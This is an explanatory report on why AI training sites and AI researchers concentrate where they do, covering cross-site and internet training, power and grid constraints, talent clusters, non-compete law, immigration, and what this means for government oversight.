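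Batch size also explains an apparent conflict with Epoch AI's earlier work. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that three-month runs would start to use chips inefficiently beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that delays between chips would make runs beyond 2 × 10³¹ impossible. The ten-gigawatt run needs 5 × 10²⁸, past the first limit. Those limits apply even inside one building, because dividing a step among more chips gives each chip less to compute and more to exchange. But the estimate assumed that batches grow fairly slowly as models grow. Using a faster growth rate from another 2024 study raises the first limit to about 3 × 10³⁰. Larger batches make each step longer, which leaves more time for every kind of data exchange. A run that can use that many chips efficiently can therefore probably also spread them across different states.

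Conventional training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 over the open internet would take 5,000 years at the upload speed of a typical home connection, about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI thinks that DiLoCo and compression can overcome much of this problem, and that gathering enough chips is harder. As of December 2025, the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. Their compute was growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs, which would close the gap in about five and a half years if both rates held. Epoch AI estimated from the sizes of Bitcoin's network and Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

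### Training across sites in practice

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster", in a company video quoted in *GPT 4.5*. He did not say how far apart the clusters were, so they may have been close together. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

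Microsoft has since built for longer distances. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that it linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,100 km apart, with fast fiber so that they can operate as one system. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". This explains the network's purpose but doesn't confirm that Microsoft has trained a particular model across both sites.

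Smaller firms can now buy something similar. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centers 83 km apart as a single cluster. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, links the product to limits on power, land and permits for new single sites. OpenAI also turned to several clusters because one was not enough. Companies seem to spread training across sites only when they run short of room at one.

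### Why the sites are large, and why they are where they are

Since training can run across distant sites, the size of the sites must have other causes as well. The main one is probably internal economies, the gains from the size of a firm's own plant. A single campus needs fewer permits, simpler software and fewer long links that might fail. Epoch AI adds that a campus is the safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across scattered sites, while a new method that sends more data between chips might work only on a campus.

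Natural advantage, above all access to power, then influences where the campus goes and how large it can get. American requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and may prefer several smaller customers in different regions. Companies therefore build where they can get power, and later have to look elsewhere for more.

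Neighboring companies could also gain by sharing inputs such as fiber, the grid and building contractors. The saving on fiber looks small. At the prices in Epoch AI's design, 100 km of new high-capacity cable costs about $6 million, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Fairwater Atlanta at $24.1 billion. Permits and delays may matter more than the price of the cable. Companies can share a strong grid only until they have used up its spare capacity, after which each newcomer makes it harder for the rest to get power. Contractors are a stronger reason to cluster, since skilled crews can move from one project to the next, but crews can also travel. Knowledge spillovers between neighboring data centers are probably weaker still, because no knowledge passes between rival companies' chips and the researchers who might exchange ideas mostly work elsewhere.

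Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, but none of the five largest AI sites that Epoch AI covers is in Virginia. This is rough evidence that AI sites do not gain a great deal from having other data centers nearby, since we would otherwise expect the largest ones to be there. Epoch AI covers seven AI sites in Virginia, as many as in Ohio and fewer than half of the 15 in Texas. STACK Infrastructure's NVA02 campus in Northern Virginia had about 61,000 H100-equivalents in February 2026, or 4 percent of what Colossus 2 has now.

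The test is limited because Epoch AI concentrates on large facilities that opened in 2024 or later, which leaves out many of the buildings that made the region a center. We also can't tell from the count whether the benefits of having neighbors are weak, or strong but canceled by a crowded grid. Either way, the net attraction for the largest AI sites appears modest.

Serving users constrains location even less than training does. Each request needs only one copy of the model, and the copies don't need to exchange data. People would not notice the delay from an extra 1,000 km, so a company can answer requests from wherever it has chips. It may still want several sites in case one fails.

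Part of training now works in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model make many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and other chips use the scores to update the model. The attempts can come from a version that is two to five updates old, so the copies don't have to wait for each update. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way over the internet, the chips making attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the updates, according to Epoch AI. As companies spend more of their compute on such methods, a smaller share of their chips has to be close together.

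### Large sites and oversight

Governments can more easily find out who is training powerful models when the chips are in a few large places. A gigawatt site needs permits, a great deal of power and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, which is how Epoch AI can estimate its size from outside. Inspectors can also visit it. But seeing a building doesn't reveal whether its chips are serving users, running many experiments or taking part in a larger training run.

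Spreading a training run across a company's own data centers weakens oversight only somewhat. Every site in the ten-gigawatt design would draw at least 300 megawatts, and a dedicated fiber network would connect them. Epoch AI thinks such a system would still be fairly easy to track. But a rule that applied only to single sites above a certain size could miss a run spread across many smaller sites, so inspectors would need to know which sites were working together.

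DiLoCo makes that harder to find out, because it can work over ordinary links between data centers. A run could then use sites too small to attract attention, perhaps in several countries with different rules. Epoch AI starts to track American sites at roughly 100 megawatts. A ten-gigawatt run would still need a hundred sites of that size, but a 100-megawatt run would need only one, or a handful of smaller sites that are much harder to find. Training over the open internet would be even harder to oversee, since thousands of participants might each own only a few chips.

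## Why do AI researchers gather in a few places, and what does that mean for governance?

AI companies put data centers wherever they can get power, but the people who design the models mostly work in a few cities. How concentrated they appear depends on who is counted. The broadest count, which the property firm CBRE compiles from LinkedIn data, covers workers with AI skills, including people who build fraud models for banks as well as researchers at AI laboratories. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) lists 98,699 such workers in the San Francisco Bay Area in June 2026, 67,949 in New York, 41,591 in Seattle and 33,515 in Washington. These four areas have 37 percent of the American total.

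Funding is far more concentrated than workers. The table compares CBRE's count with job postings from Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), funding since 2020 from CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026), and Crunchbase data reported in The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*.

| What is counted | Bay Area share (%) |
|---|---|
| US workers with AI skills, June 2026 | about 15 |
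| US job postings related to AI, 2025 report | 13 |
| US venture funding for AI since 2020 | 80 |
| World venture funding for AI, 2025 | 60 |
| World venture deals in AI, 2025 | 22 |

The last two rows imply that the average Bay Area deal was more than five times as large as the average deal elsewhere. A single company can shift such totals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, close to a third of all venture funding worldwide (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Funding also exaggerates how much of the work happens in the Bay Area, because AI companies spend much of their money on chips, many of which are in other states.

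The other major centers are in China. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) looked at every paper accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* (The Economist, 2026) sampled 600 of those papers and traced where their authors worked, following the method of two earlier studies. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the results of those studies.

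| NeurIPS | Authors at US institutions (%) | Authors at Chinese institutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59 | 11 |
| 2022 | 42 | 28 |
| 2025 | 32 | 37 |

Some of this change may reflect who publishes. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. The United States is still ahead by other measures. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. American private investment was 23 times China's, although The Next Web (2026) notes that such data probably miss a lot of Chinese state money.

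### Do clusters make inventors more productive?

Patents provide the best evidence that talented people become better at research by gathering in the same city, which they might do even if it didn't improve their work. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2019) followed 109,846 prolific American inventors between 1971 and 2007. He defined an inventor's cluster as the other inventors in the same city, field and year, and measured how the inventor's output changed with the size of the cluster.

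Moretti compared each inventor's output across years, controlling for the inventor's firm and for anything that affected a whole city in a given year, such as a new airport. He found an elasticity of 0.066, which means that an inventor whose cluster doubles in size produces about 4.7 percent more patents a year. Output rose only after inventors moved to larger clusters, so big clusters don't seem to have simply hired people whose work was already improving.

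Kodak's decline gave Moretti a separate test. In 1996 the company employed about half of all inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film, and Kodak's inventors in the city fell from more than 1,200 to 204 by 2007. Rochester's cluster shrank by about half for a reason that had little to do with its other firms. Moretti excluded everyone at Kodak or in photography and compared the rest with inventors in other cities. Those who had been in Rochester in 1996 lost about 20 percent of their output relative to the others, wherever they lived by 2007. The loss remained when he also excluded fields likely to have supplied Kodak.

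That loss is surprisingly large, since at an elasticity of 0.066, halving a cluster should reduce output by only about 4.5 percent. The margin of error is wide, and comparing everyone who was patenting in each year, instead of following the same people, gives a loss of 7 to 10 percent. Kodak's collapse may also have hurt its neighbors in other ways, and Moretti calls the result "by no means direct proof" of spillovers.

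The estimate from the full sample is more reliable. The Bay Area has about 3.6 times as many AI workers as Boston, so with an elasticity of 0.066, a researcher who moved from Boston to the Bay Area would become about 9 percent more productive. The gain could be larger in AI, because with fewer controls, the elasticity is 0.19 for computer science and 0.11 for all fields. But the data end in 2007, and AI researchers often publish their results or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

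Distance also seems to matter within teams. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu studied 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications and found that teams with members in different cities were consistently less likely to produce disruptive work. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it had built on (Axios, *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas*, 2023).

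These teams weren't randomly assigned, and remote teams may take on different kinds of projects. The finding also concerns people who already work together. It may help explain why AI companies, according to CBRE, mostly require full-time work in person. But a laboratory could meet that requirement far from its rivals, so the finding doesn't explain why rival laboratories choose the same city.

### How ideas pass between rivals

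Rivals can learn from one another by hiring each other's staff. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes laboratories trying to keep researchers by offering very high pay and imposing strict non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. Such an agreement can bind a researcher in London, where DeepMind is based, but nearly all of them have been unenforceable in California since 1872.

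In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Each firm would like to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's. Because California firms can't use non-competes to do this, engineers take what they know from one employer to the next, and Gilson thought firms gained more from this exchange than they lost.

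Later research supports the claim that the law makes people change jobs more often. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters elsewhere. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Michigan provided a better test when it began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that its inventors then changed jobs about 8 percent less, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce them. Neither study shows that the extra job changes made a region more inventive, which Gilson's argument also requires.

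Informal talk is harder to observe. Moretti found that inventors who moved to larger clusters cited more patents, especially local ones, as would be expected if they were hearing about their neighbors' work. The common belief that AI researchers trade ideas at Bay Area parties is plausible, but nobody has published a similar test for AI laboratories.

Investors could also keep researchers in a cluster, because those who want to start a company can find backers nearby. But investors may equally be following the researchers. A cluster can also begin for reasons unrelated to business. Moretti recounts that Microsoft's founders moved from Albuquerque to Seattle in 1979 to be near their families, although Albuquerque had the more developed software industry. Seattle now has the third-largest group of AI workers in North America.

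Sorting must explain part of the Bay Area's lead, since Stanford and Berkeley train researchers there and its technology companies pay the highest average wages on the continent. In Moretti's data, though, correcting for lasting differences between inventors raised the estimated gain from clusters. The correction would have lowered the estimate if the best inventors had simply been choosing the largest clusters. Laboratories that now compete for a few hundred famous researchers may well sort people more strongly than patenting firms did.

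### Could AI disperse the cities that build it?

In a literature review on scaling in human societies, Goff (2026) expects AI to weaken cities. Telephones and the internet made experts easier to reach, but AI can answer questions without an expert, so people have less need to live near one.

Goff's main evidence is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose 14 percent on average and 34 percent among novices, but hardly at all among experienced agents. The assistant seemed to work by passing on the habits of the best agents, which novices might otherwise have picked up from colleagues. This is good evidence that AI can replace some learning from coworkers, but all the agents worked for the same company, and the researchers did not test whether the assistant gave them less reason to live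 in a city.

Goff makes an exception for research. A support agent needs to learn what others already know, while researchers combine ideas into something new. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that researchers combine ideas better together, so clusters of them might survive even if AI disperses most other office work.

Goff also predicts that β, the elasticity of GDP per head with respect to city population, will be at least one percentage point lower in 2035 than in 2025. Estimates of β usually fall between 0.05 and 0.10. If β fell from 0.08 to 0.07, a city ten times larger than another would be about 17.5 percent richer per head instead of 20 percent. Goff acknowledges that AI might fizzle out, that other forces might offset its effect, or that AI might instead concentrate activity. The prediction could also come true for reasons unrelated to AI.

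Goff doesn't list one difficulty, which is that β measures sorting as well as agglomeration economies. Between 1980 and 2010, the raw American wage gap between cities and other places widened while the part that cities themselves seem to cause shrank. The same could happen again, so β might stay high even if he is right about knowledge. He suggests a more direct test, which is to check whether the extra pay young workers earn in large cities is smaller in industries more exposed to AI. As far as he knows, nobody has tried it.

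Other evidence suggests that AI will stay concentrated in a few places. Bay Area startups of all kinds raised $154 billion in 2025, compared with $118 billion for the next ten startup centers combined (Walker 2026, *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone*). In *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, the investor Elad Gil calculates that generative AI companies went from 2 to 22 percent of the value of all private companies worth over a billion dollars between 2024 and 2026, and he expects this to concentrate wealth further in the Bay Area. An earlier Brookings article on generative AI jobs cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that most disruptive technologies of the past twenty years stayed highly concentrated in the places that pioneered them.

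AI workers, however, are spreading out. In 2024 the Bay Area, Seattle and New York had 44 percent of American AI workers by CBRE's count, according to CoStar's *Artificial intelligence jobs surge, lifting office demand in these cities*. CBRE's 2026 figures put their share at about 32 percent. Some of the drop may only reflect more people listing AI skills on LinkedIn. Together with the funding data, the drop suggests that work using AI is dispersing while ownership of the companies that build it remains concentrated.

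Goff's exception for research may also weaken as AI does more of that work. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae (October 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

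Having many colleagues nearby is worth less if Claude can answer the questions a researcher once took to them. But a researcher who directs many AI agents can put a good idea to use much faster, so chance conversations that produce good ideas are worth more. Similarly, in Glaeser and Ponzetto's model of cities, inventors gain from being together when others can apply their ideas more widely. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in an AI laboratory. The second effect seems likely to be larger while people still choose the research directions, and to fade if AI takes over that choice too.

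### What governments can do with a cluster

Employment law generally follows the place where people work, which gives California direct power over laboratories with staff there. Examples include its rule on non-competes and SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most powerful AI models that protects certain employees who report serious dangers. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety plans, but a state can often impose such duties on any company that does business there, so California would probably keep some of its influence even if the laboratories left.

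A headquarters gives state officials another kind of leverage. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it sought the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. California's attorney general announced that he had secured safety commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state, so he evidently thought its location was worth bargaining for. American states have no comparable leverage over laboratories in Beijing.

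Immigration policy affects who can join a cluster, and seems to have less effect on who leaves. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite years of visa delays and accusations of spying. Newer researchers are less likely to come. The Economist found that 68 percent of NeurIPS authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees had stayed in China in 2025, up from about a third in 2019. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in the last year.

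Visa policy is a likely cause, but Chinese laboratories have also become much better places to work, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 271 researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, and found that more than half had never held a position outside China. The United States can easily make its AI cluster less attractive, but it has little influence over researchers who never planned to come.

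Clustering might also spread safety methods from one laboratory to another, although the evidence concerns technical knowledge in general. Clustering probably does more to spread trade secrets. Researchers who invent a better safety test usually want rivals to use it and can publish it, while a secret training method mostly gets out when people talk or change jobs. California enforces trade-secret law, but it is easier to prove that an engineer copied files than that she remembered an idea. Fast leaks would shorten a laboratory's lead and leave it less time to test a model before a rival caught up. This is a reasonable conjecture, but nobody seems to have tested it.

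There is even less evidence that living in the same place gives AI developers the same outlook. *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, reports that Brookings (2021) warned of group-think and geographic bias in an industry with so few centers. The worry is sensible, since people who share employers, investors and friends may overlook the same risks. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety, and they started their company in the same city. Both companies went on to build increasingly powerful models, so they did not disagree about whether such models should be built at all.
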